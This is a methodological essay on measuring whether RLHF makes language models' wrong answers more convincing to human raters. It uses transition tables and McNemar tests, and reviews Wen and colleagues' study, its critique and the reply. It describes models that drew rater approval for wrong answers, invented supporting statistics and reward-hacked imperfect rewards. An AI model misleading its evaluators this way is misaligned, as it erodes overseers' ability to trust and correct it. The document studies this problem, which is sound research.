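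It also matters whether a wrong answer or a refusal replaces the correct answer, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues count avoided questions separately from wrong answers for this kind of reason. A table with only correct and wrong categories usually counts refusals as wrong, which makes some broken answers look worse than they are.

However, someone who starts with the later model has no habits to disrupt, so a wrong answer harms them equally whether or not the earlier model got the question right. Some answers would also flip between right and wrong if one unchanged model answered twice, and no one could have safely relied on a correct answer that the earlier model gave only some of the time.

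Weighting broken answers more heavily than fixed ones can also make a useful update look like a failure. If each broken answer counts *w* times as much as a fixed one, gains and losses cancel at *w* = 1.4 in Table A and at about 1.1 in Table B. At *w* = 1.5, both updates score as net losses even though both raise accuracy.

Echterhoff and colleagues accept that it may not be worth keeping a new model consistent with a poor predecessor. To reduce negative flips, they train the new model further, pulling its predictions towards the old model's wherever the new model gets a word wrong. With Phi 1.5, this lowered the score on the mathematics problems from 30.02% to 26.99% and cut the negative flip rate by only 0.04 points. But with Llama 2 on HellaSwag, the same method raised accuracy from 72.91% to 79.53% and cut the negative flip rate from 10.27% to 6.10%. Reducing negative flips therefore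 doesn't always require giving up accuracy.

Giving broken answers more weight than fixed ones is most justified when a company is replacing a model that people already use, and when the earlier model consistently gave the correct answer and raters approved it. Equal weights are a better starting point for the more general question of how preference training changes a model's answers. Evaluators should report the fixed and broken counts separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

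## Wrong answers that raters newly approve

Tables A and B show how the overall false positive rate can mislead. The rate rises by the same amount in both tables, but the two models are wrong on different questions, because items that become correct after training leave the group of wrong answers and items that become wrong join it.

Each model's wrong answers can be split into those on items both models got wrong and those on items only that model got wrong. This separates the change in which questions the models get wrong from any change in how convincing the wrong answers are.

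| Wrong answers that raters approved | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both-wrong items, earlier model | 35 of 86 (40.7%) | 33 of 60 (55.0%) |
| Both-wrong items, later model | 56 of 86 (65.1%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Fixed items, earlier model | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Broken items, later model | 6 of 10 (60.0%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| All wrong answers, earlier model | 40 of 100 (40.0%) | 40 of 100 (40.0%) |
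| All wrong answers, later model | 62 of 96 (64.6%) | 62 of 96 (64.6%) |

On items answered wrong both before and after training, approval rises by 24 points in Table A and falls by almost 2 points in Table B. The overall approval rate for wrong answers rises in Table B only because training changed which questions were answered wrong. It corrected 40 wrong answers, of which raters had approved 17.5%, and introduced 36 new ones, of which they approved 83.3%.

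### Comparing approval on the same questions

The remedy is to compare approval only on both-wrong items, as Wen and colleagues do in their published false positive rates. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Both models answered the same questions, so the two sets of answers cannot differ in topic or difficulty.
2. Every answer in both sets is wrong, so every approval is a mistake.
3. The raters for the two sets are alike and do not know which model wrote an answer.
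4. If raters approve the later model's answers more often, and by more than chance, the cause must therefore lie in the answers.

On these items, the change in approvals is the number of wrong answers that gained approval (WR to WA) minus the number that lost it (WA to WR). This is 26 − 5 = 21 in Table A and 4 − 5 = −1 in Table B. Both cells are needed because disagreement among raters will move some items in each direction even if the answers are equally convincing before and after training.

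In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar restriction when measuring how often AI models catch errors in other models' answers. They included only problems on which every answering model had made at least one mistake. On mathematics problems, one checker rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from a stronger Qwen model. The stronger models' wrong solutions contained fewer self-contradictions and other surface errors, and often carried an early mistake consistently through to the end. The experiment compared different models rather than one model before and after training, but it shows that errors on the same set of problems can differ greatly in how easy they are to catch.

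### Are the two answers equally wrong?

One wrong program may fail only in a rare case while another fails every test. If the later model's errors are smaller, raters have a better excuse for missing them. Wen and colleagues print four pairs of wrong programs in which raters caught the earlier model's error but missed the later model's. These are the shares of the benchmark's own tests that each program passed:

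| Pair | Earlier model's program (error caught) | Later model's program (error missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 58.1% | 32.6% |

The program that fooled the raters passed fewer tests in two pairs and more in the other two. Four hand-picked examples can't show which is more common. Evaluators could find out by recording the share of tests each wrong program passes and comparing approval among pairs with similar shares.

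In multiple-choice tests, the two models may choose different wrong options. Wen and colleagues avoided this in their reading task by cutting each question to two options, so two wrong answers always pick the same option and differ only in the argument for it. With more options, the rate at which wrong answers match varies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for legal questions.

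Those figures mostly compare models that different companies built. A model and its trained successor will probably agree more often, since two closely related Llama models in the study by Kim, Garg and colleagues agreed on 97% of the items both got wrong. When the two wrong options differ, raters may approve the later answer because its option is more tempting, even though its argument is no better. Evaluators can check this by separating the both-wrong items where the models chose the same option from those where they chose different ones. If approval rises on the same-option items, the likely cause is the wording or argument.

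### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Items that the model answers wrongly both before and after preference training are harder than average, and probably harder for raters too. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions that are easy for people also tend to be easy for models. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

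The comparison is still fair, because both models' answers face the same difficulty. But the 65.1% in Table A is the approval rate only for errors on questions that both models got wrong, and raters might catch more of the errors on easier questions. Difficulty may matter less than one would expect, though. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that AI checkers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but their success at catching wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty, although human raters could differ.

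Mistakes in the gold labels are a more serious problem. Suppose the answer key is wrong and both models give the correct answer. The item will count as both wrong, and if raters reject the earlier answer and approve the later one, it will appear in the table as a newly approved wrong answer even though the raters' judgement improved. Such items will tend to collect in the both-wrong block, because good models will often both give the correct answer that the key marks wrong. Evaluators should therefore recheck the gold labels for the whole block, since correcting only the WR to WA cell would bias the comparison towards finding no effect.

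### Tracing approved errors to their origin

The both-wrong comparison leaves out every broken answer. In Table B, raters approved 30 of the 36 broken answers. An evaluator who reported only the both-wrong comparison, where approval fell from 55.0% to 53.3%, would make a harmful update look harmless.

To fill this gap, evaluators can start from the later model's approved errors and trace each one back to its state under the earlier model. Both tables have 62 such errors:

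| State under the earlier model | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| CA: correct and approved | 5 | 26 |
| CR: correct and rejected | 1 | 4 |
| WA: wrong and approved | 30 | 28 |
| WR: wrong and rejected | 26 | 4 |
| Total | 62 | 62 |

In each table, about half of the wrong answers that raters approved after training were to questions where the earlier model's answer was also wrong and approved. Most of the newly approved wrong answers in Table A were to questions that the earlier model also got wrong, while most of those in Table B replaced correct answers.

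The trace measures the harm but doesn't explain why raters approved the broken answers. Raters had also approved the earlier model's correct answers to 28 of the 36 broken questions in Table B, so they may approve almost any answer to these questions. Or the later model's errors may be unusually convincing. An evaluator would need to see how raters treat the earlier model's wrong answers to the same questions to distinguish these explanations, but the table has none. Asking the earlier model each question several more times may produce some.

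### The same problem in medical trials

Statisticians face a similar difficulty when a treatment affects who survives. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented example of a drug trial that measures quality of life after two years, which is possible only for patients who survive. Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears to lower quality of life.

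But the two groups of survivors contain different kinds of patients. Patients who would survive either way score 900 with the drug and 700 without it, a gain of 200. The drug also saves some very ill patients, who score only 600 and lower the treated average. It kills some patients who would have scored 800 without it, so they raise only the untreated average.

Rubin's solution is to sort patients by what would happen to them under both treatments and to compare quality of life only among those who would survive either way. Frangakis and Rubin set out this approach, called principal stratification, in 2002. The both-wrong comparison has the same structure. A rater can wrongly approve an answer only if the answer is wrong, just as a patient can have a quality of life only if they are alive. Being wrong therefore plays the part of survival, strange as that sounds:

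| Patients in the trial | Items in the transition table |
|---|---|
| Survive either way | Both wrong |
| Survive only with the drug | Broken |
| Survive only without the drug | Fixed |
| Die either way | Both correct |

In a trial, nobody can observe which group a patient belongs to, because each patient either takes the drug or does not. Without assumptions, the data in Rubin's example are consistent with any effect from −200 to +200 on those who would survive either way. Researchers often narrow the range by assuming that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, as *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* does for remote care of older people. In Rubin's example that assumption is false and gives a range of −150 to 0, which excludes the true effect of +200. Evaluators of language models don't need such assumptions because they can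 put every question to both models.

### When group membership depends on chance

Dawid and Didelez (2012) object in *Imagine a Can Opener* that these groups often do not exist. They argue that if a patient's response is partly random, it makes no sense to ask which group the patient belongs to.

This objection applies to language models too, since they usually choose each word partly at random. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that two identical copies of a model can differ on which questions they answer correctly. A model may therefore answer a question wrongly in one run and correctly in the next.

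One answer is to treat "both wrong" as something that happens to a question with a certain frequency. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take five answers per question from each model and pair every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which gives up to 25 pairs. If the earlier model is wrong in four of its five answers and the later model in three, then 12 of the 25 pairs are both wrong. The question can then count towards the comparison with a weight of 12/25:

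change in approval = Σ e × l × (later approval − earlier approval) / Σ e × l

Here *e* and *l* are the chances that the earlier and later models get a question wrong, the two approvals are the chances that a rater approves a wrong answer to it from each model, and Σ is the sum over all questions. No question has to belong permanently to any group. A table with one independent answer from each model estimates the same quantity with more noise. Taking more answers reduces the noise but gives raters more to judge.

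Corvelo Benz and colleagues propose giving both models the same random draws, so that neither has better luck than the other. This doesn't change either model's accuracy, and with shared draws, comparing their accuracy took up to 75% fewer samples. But it changes which answers are paired, so the both-wrong group could differ from the one that independent draws would produce. Evaluators should say which method they used.

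Dawid and Didelez raise the more practical objection that nobody deciding on a treatment can identify the patients who would survive either way. Similarly, a person asking a new question does not know whether both models would get it wrong. The both-wrong comparison helps explain what training did, but it doesn't measure that person's risk. The share of all questions that end in an approved wrong answer is more useful for that, and it rises from 20% to 31% in both tables.

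### Approval is not evidence of intent

A newly approved wrong answer does not show that the model tried to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues call the effect they studied "unintended", but they mean that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open whether the model intended it.

Selection alone could produce the effect. If convincing arguments for wrong answers earn high rewards, preference training will make them more common whether or not the model has any information that the answers are wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the increase, but it doesn't show whether the model had anything like intent.

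On the 90 items in Table A that both models answered correctly, raters approved 63 answers before training and 68 after, a rise of under 6 points, compared with 24 points on the items both models got wrong. If training had only made the model's style clearer or more confident, approval should have risen by more similar amounts on both sets, although approval of correct answers had less room to rise. The gap suggests that errors in particular became harder to spot. That could happen simply because the later model contradicts itself less often when it is wrong.

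Approved errors also don't always reflect a general skill at persuasion. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", often with an AI judge deciding which answers to reward. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

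They also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which ones earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36%, as expected by chance.

The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A persuasive style might spread in the same way, although short factual answers leave little room for one. Evaluators measuring persuasion should therefore use questions outside the training data, so that memorised errors do not inflate the count.

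## The study by Wen and colleagues and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues come closest to a full transition table. They collected all the data needed for one but published only totals and rates. Three other researchers have since argued that faults in the training produced much of the effect.

### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two options and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem.

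Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For reading, the earlier model was a version of Llama 2 that had learned to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. For programming, it was a version of DeepSeek-Coder that had learned to imitate 2,148 solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained these models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, in three settings with different rewards:

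- Reading with a task-specific reward, from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments like these.
- Reading with a general reward, from a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.
- Programming, where a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest unit tests.

The programming reward used no human ratings, but it imitated how raters check programs. In a pilot study, raters mostly did this by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and those verdicts (0.49).

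Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The researchers had first hired 45 and 20 people for the two tasks, respectively, and dropped those who performed badly or worked carelessly in a training round, including some who agreed with whatever arguments the model produced. So the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the original recruits.

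Raters had 3 minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers assigned the questions at random, hid which model had written each answer, and never gave a rater the same question twice.

Raters reported their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. The confidence levels mean little. For programs, raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 at partial confidence; for a wrong verdict, they earned $1 and $2 respectively. Claiming full confidence therefore paid more on average whenever the rater's chance of being right was above one in six. But raters still earned most by choosing the verdict they believed, and a transition table uses only the verdict.

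### How they chose the questions

Wen and colleagues used 250 questions in each setting. They first drew 200 questions, balanced between those that both models got right and those that both got wrong. They then drew 50 more from the questions that only one model got right.

This gave them about 100 both-wrong items, enough for a reasonable comparison of false positive rates. But the sample no longer reflected how often each combination occurs, so they reweighted the verdicts before calculating accuracy, approval and raters' overall error rate. For example, if the models differed in correctness on 40% of all questions, the 50 such items would make up 20% of the sample, so each would have to count twice.

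The weak point of this design is the small number of fixed and broken answers. They cover eight of the sixteen cells but total only 50 items, an average of about six per cell. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the 50 were fixed and how many were broken.

### What changed after training

Approval rose in all three settings, while accuracy barely changed:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
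|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval rate | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate on both-wrong items | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters' error rate is the share of all answers they misjudged, including correct answers they rejected. In the task-specific setting it ended at 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

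These figures also show which answers gained approval. The error rate is WA plus CR, as a share of all answers, and the approval rate minus accuracy is WA minus CR. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, then:

change in WA = (change in error rate + change in approval rate) / 2

change in CR = (change in error rate − change in approval rate) / 2

Approved wrong answers rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three settings, in the order of the table. Rejected correct answers rose by about 5 points in the first setting, fell by 1 in the second and did not change in the third. If accuracy changed by two points, each of these results would shift by only one point. Wrong answers therefore account for nearly all of the rise in approval, whereas most of the rise in the experiment by Palod and colleagues came from correct answers.

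Raters tried at least as hard with the later model. They used the full three minutes to judge reading-comprehension answers from both models. They spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the earlier model's) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The raters' comments suggest that the later reading model misled them because it argued consistently for its choice and its invented evidence was more convincing. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In one example, the later model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

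The later model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Raters relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests, which is unsurprising because training had rewarded programs for passing easy tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and collected verdicts on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The much smaller rise in the false positive rate on the reading task is hard to interpret. The reward there depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward good arguments, and raters often chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counted as rejection, weak arguments alone would have kept the false positive rate down. The programming control is better evidence because raters became more confident and their confidence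 matched their accuracy more closely.

### A test across raters, not questions

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters could have produced the result. They compared each rater's error rate on the earlier model's answers with the same rater's error rate on the later model's. The error rate was higher for the later model among 71% of raters in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general setting and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if training had no effect.

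This is good evidence that the effect was not confined to a few people, but it doesn't show whether the effect would appear on other questions. If the later model happened to write unusually convincing arguments for 15 of the 250 questions, random assignment would spread those 15 among the raters. Many raters' error rates would then rise, and the test could give a small p-value. A new set of questions might show a much smaller rise.

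The tests also use the overall error rate rather than the false positive rate, so rejected correct answers affect the result. A test on the questions answered wrongly both before and after training would have to pair the two verdicts on each question, and Wen and colleagues report no such test.

### What the missing cells could contain

Anyone with the item-level verdicts could build the real table, but the published materials described here do not include them. According to the paper, its GitHub repository holds the code. The two released models, *MisleadLM-QA* and *MisleadLM-code*, contain only weights and configuration files. The study's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, does not link to a dataset.

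Without them, the published percentages still limit the possible values of the four cells in the both-wrong block. The ranges and p-values below are calculated from those percentages, not reported in the study, and assume exactly 100 both-wrong items and one verdict on each answer.

| Both-wrong items, out of 100 | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
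| Approved under the earlier model | 41 | 47 | 30 |
| Approved under the later model | 65 | 70 | 48 |
| WR to WA (newly approved) | 24 to 59 | 23 to 53 | 18 to 48 |
| WA to WR (newly rejected) | 0 to 35 | 0 to 30 | 0 to 30 |
| Largest possible p-value | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.042 |

These lower limits are far more informative than those for Tables A and B, where the totals were consistent with anything from 0 to 60 newly approved wrong answers. Because Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on matched items, at least 24 of the 59 errors that raters caught in the first setting must have been replaced by errors that they missed. The minimum is 23 of 53 in the second setting and 18 of 70 in programming.

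The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares the gains with the losses among discordant pairs, the items whose verdict changed. The same net gain is weaker evidence when more verdicts changed in both directions, so the largest possible number of discordant pairs gives the largest p-value. In programming, that maximum would be 48 items gaining approval and 30 losing it. A stricter, exact version of the test raises the three p-values to about 0.018, 0.016 and 0.054.

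The worst case is very unlikely. In programming, it requires that raters never approved both wrong programs for the same problem. They probably did approve both for some problems, since a problem that leads to hard-to-spot errors in one program probably leads to them in another.

The assumption of 100 items is less secure, because no whole number of approvals out of 100 gives 29.6% or 47.9%. Among totals up to 100, only 71 items can produce both programming percentages, with 21 approvals before training and 34 after. At least 13 items would then have gone from WR to WA, and the largest possible p-value would be about 0.08, or 0.11 with the exact test. If the verdicts on a problem before and after training were unrelated, about 24 items would gain approval and 11 would lose it, for a p-value of about 0.03.

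For reading with the task-specific reward, 83 is the only number of items up to 100 that reproduces both percentages, with 34 approvals before training and 54 after. The largest possible p-value is then about 0.02. For the general reward, no number of items up to 100 reproduces both, so some answers probably had no usable verdict or more than one.

The reported working time suggests that each answer typically received one verdict. At that rate, the main experiment would take about 126 hours and the control about 32 more, close to the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues report. But they also report how well raters agreed on programs, so some programs must have received more than one verdict.

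### The critique

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on the study and first reran its code for the general reading setting (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). Like the original researchers, they found that the reward rose during training while accuracy did not. Their trained models also gave the same letter about 98% of the time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. The model that Wen's team had released answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

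When Chandna and colleagues looked for a cause, they found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model. To check how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. It found too little information in the shortened version for 86 to 88% of the questions. These are one model's judgements, but GPT-4o answered over 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

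With two options, a model that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would reach only about 57%. The earlier model already scored about 52%, so training could not have made it much more accurate.

The reward models received the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the story. They could learn what a convincing argument looks like, but they could not check whether an argument matched the story. Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper does not mention this omission. The paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the answering model's inputs, although that model received part of it. A reader could easily have assumed that both lists were abbreviated.

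Chandna and colleagues then made three changes. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and revised the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%.

They also tried the new model and prompts with the stories cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but there was no longer any "reward hacking", which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls. This does not fit their claim that the missing story text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The text was still missing when the reward hacking disappeared, so the change of model or prompts must have mattered too. Their definition is also narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat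 may still be learning to write more persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or retrain a model with the task-specific reward. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. But they argue that this experiment shows little about how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF, and they think its faults probably inflated the results.

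### The reply

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate. They wanted to see whether imperfect supervision would lead a model to mislead people. They had neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception directly. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. They added that popular software for this kind of training often cuts long inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem.

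The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. The raters in the study had three minutes and could search the passage for a quotation. The reward model was supposed to imitate them but had no passage to search, so training could reward invented quotations that a rater might have caught.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reports the effect under "a standard RLHF pipeline". Developers may often cut inputs short, but few would knowingly train a model on questions it usually cannot answer. The experiment is better evidence about the effects of very poor supervision than about RLHF in general.

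### How the dispute affects the table

None of this changes the raters' verdicts. They approved more of the later models' wrong answers, and the minimum counts of newly approved wrong answers still apply to these models. The dispute is about why those counts are so high and whether other training would produce similar ones.

Cutting the stories mainly affects how many answers change from wrong to correct. A model that cannot see the relevant part of a story has little chance of learning to answer correctly by reading better, so any rise in approval has to come mostly from more convincing arguments. A table from this experiment would therefore understate how many errors preference training can correct when the model has the information it needs.

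Because the reward model judged arguments without seeing the story, it had little basis for scoring correct answers above wrong ones, so training was unlikely to make correct answers more common. If the reward model favoured convincing arguments, approval should have risen for right and wrong answers alike, with items moving from CR to CA as well as from WR to WA. But the totals suggest that approval of correct answers hardly rose in the general setting and fell by about 5 points in the task-specific one. The missing story explains why training did not favour correct answers, but it does not fully explain why approval rose mainly for wrong ones.

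### A preference for one letter

A tendency to favour one letter can create many fixed and broken answers without any learning. On a two-option question, every change of answer turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

Suppose there are 200 questions, and "A" is correct for half of them. The earlier model answers "B" 88.5% of the time and the later model gives its favourite letter 98% of the time, both regardless of the question. The expected counts are:

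| | Later model favours "A" | Later model favours "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87 | 13 |
| Broken | 87 | 13 |
| Both correct | 13 | 87 |
| Both wrong | 13 | 87 |
| Accuracy, before and after | 50% | 50% |

If the favourite letter changes from "B" to "A", the table shows 174 answers switching between right and wrong, 87 in each direction. Training has changed only which letter the model favours, but the counts alone could be mistaken for learning and forgetting. Since the favourite letter varied between Chandna and colleagues' runs, two runs of the same training could produce very different tables.

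Evaluators can detect this by making a separate table for each correct letter. In the first column of the example, almost all the fixed answers are to questions where "A" is correct, and almost all the broken ones to questions where "B" is. Evaluators can also ask every question twice with the options swapped and see whether the model keeps the same letter.

The sampling method used by Wen and colleagues would hide the problem. They drew 200 items where the two answers had the same correctness and 50 where it differed. They would have drawn the same numbers from either column, and only the weights would differ. If the later model favoured "A", those 50 items would represent 87% of all questions, and the weighted approval rate would depend mostly on them. Publishing the weights would show whether this happened.

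The comparison of false positive rates is much safer. When a question has only two options, both models' wrong answers to it are the same letter, so raters' preference for a letter cannot explain why they approve one answer and not the other. But if both models nearly always answer "B", the questions they both get wrong are mostly those where "A" is correct, and these may be no harder than the rest.

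### What the repaired training leaves open

A rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% means that at least 23 of every 100 items went from wrong to correct and at most 28 were wrong both times. Nobody has asked raters to judge the repaired model's answers, so we don't know how convincing the remaining errors are compared with before.

The gain in accuracy could matter more to users than any gain in persuasiveness. On the both-wrong items in the general setting, raters approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. If those rates held for all wrong answers, then with the original accuracy of about 52% before training and 50% after, approved wrong answers would rise from about 22 to 35 in every 100 answers. With the repaired training, they would fall from about 24 to 20, even though raters would be more likely to approve each error.

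For the same reason, the repaired training does not refute the claim that RLHF makes errors more convincing. Chandna and colleagues treat reward hacking as an important precondition for misleading people, but a model can become more accurate and also argue more persuasively when it is wrong. Testing this would require raters to judge both models' answers to the questions that the repaired model still gets wrong.

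The critique is weaker for programming. Chandna and colleagues found that the code truncated about 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens during training. The limit may have encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to read. It could also produce newly approved wrong answers in a less worrying way. If the earlier model's programs often stopped halfway because they reached the limit, raters would reject them at once, while a later model that had learned to write shorter programs would at least produce complete ones. Evaluators could check this by recounting only items with a full problem description and two complete programs.

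The critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result. Their objections affect this result the least, but it has the weakest statistical support, with only 10 raters, a p-value of 0.049 across them and perhaps as few as 71 both-wrong items.

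## Paired tests for the table

Some items would move between cells even if training had no effect, so evaluators need to know whether a net gain is larger than chance would produce. They usually use McNemar's test, which also gave the upper limits on the p-values for the study by Wen and colleagues. For most questions about a transition table, the main task is choosing which two counts to compare.

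### Why the two rates are not independent

Suppose two models each answer a separate random sample of 200 questions. If one sample happens to be easy, only one model benefits. If both models answer the same 200 questions, an easy sample raises both scores, and much of the luck cancels in the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expresses this as:

variance of the difference = (variance of earlier scores + variance of later scores − 2 × covariance) / N

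N is the number of questions. The covariance is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. In Table A, both models answer 90 of the 200 questions correctly, compared with an expected 52 if their results were unrelated. The standard error of the change in accuracy, which measures its typical chance variation, is 2.4 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 5.0 points. In Table B, where both models are correct on only 64 questions, the paired standard error is 4.4 points, so pairing reduces it much less.

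The benefit varies just as widely in practice. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested seven models before and after fine-tuning on Arabic reading questions. The paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

It also depends on the outcome. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models the same 100 orthodontic questions. Whether an answer contained any unsupported claim depended little on the question (the correlation between answers to the same question was 0.07), but whether it contained a clinically consequential error depended heavily on the question (0.83). The second correlation is high partly because the scoring rules mostly confined consequential errors to the 45 questions with an invented premise.

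Ignoring the pairing usually makes a test too cautious, so it raises too few false alarms and misses real effects. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* simulated medical studies that match treated patients with similar untreated ones. The treatment had no effect in 20 of the scenarios, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. A test for independent samples did so less than 4% of the time in 14 of them. The rate for McNemar's test never fell below 4% and exceeded 6% only once.

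### How McNemar's test works

McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) gave formulas for comparing two rates measured on the same cases. The test uses only the discordant pairs. Let *b* be the number of items that moved in one direction, such as from rejected to approved, and *c* the number that moved in the other.

1. If neither direction is favoured, each of the b + c discordant items is equally likely to have moved either way, like a coin toss.
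2. The count b then follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. Its average is (b + c)/2 and its variance is (b + c)/4.
3. The distance of b from its average is (b − c)/2. Dividing this by the standard deviation, √(b + c)/2, gives (b − c)/√(b + c).
4. Squaring the result gives McNemar's statistic:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

With enough discordant pairs, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time when changes in both directions are equally likely. Exact and mid-p versions of the test exist for small counts.

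The test gives no indication of how large the change is. For that, score each item +1 if it moved in the first direction, −1 if it moved in the second and 0 if it did not move. The average score is the change in the rate, and the spread of the scores gives a 95% interval:

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Items that did not move affect the interval because they count towards N, but they drop out of the test statistic.

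Haj Ahmed and colleagues used this interval, and two of their results show why turnover matters. After fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained two points on each of two sets of 100 questions, one in Korean and one in Maltese. It fixed two Korean answers and broke none, which gave an interval of −0.7 to 4.7 points. It fixed four Maltese answers and broke two, which gave a wider interval of −2.8 to 6.8 points.

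Haj Ahmed and colleagues use these intervals to describe uncertainty and explicitly decline to endorse significance testing. They point out that people often misread a confidence interval as the probable range of the true value. The 95% means that the method produces intervals containing the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Evaluators who share their doubts can report the intervals without p-values, but anyone deciding whether to release a model will need a rule for when a change is large enough to act on.

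### Matching the test to the question

An evaluator can apply the same formulas to correctness, to approval or to approval on the both-wrong items. Only the counts differ:

| What changed | Moves up and down | Statistic | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A: correctness | 14 and 10 | 0.67 | 2.0 (−2.8 to 6.8) |
| Table A: approval | 43 and 13 | 16.1 | 15.0 (8.0 to 22.0) |
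| Table A: approval on both-wrong items | 26 and 5 | 14.2 | 24.4 (12.8 to 36.0) |
| Table B: correctness | 40 and 36 | 0.21 | 2.0 (−6.5 to 10.5) |
| Table B: approval | 40 and 10 | 18.0 | 15.0 (8.4 to 21.6) |
| Table B: approval on both-wrong items | 4 and 5 | 0.11 | −1.7 (−11.5 to 8.1) |

For correctness in Table A, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.54 (the chi-squared approximation gives 0.41). Approval rose by far more than chance would explain in both tables, but on the both-wrong items only Table A has a clear rise. In the both-wrong rows, N counts only those items, 86 in Table A and 60 in Table B.

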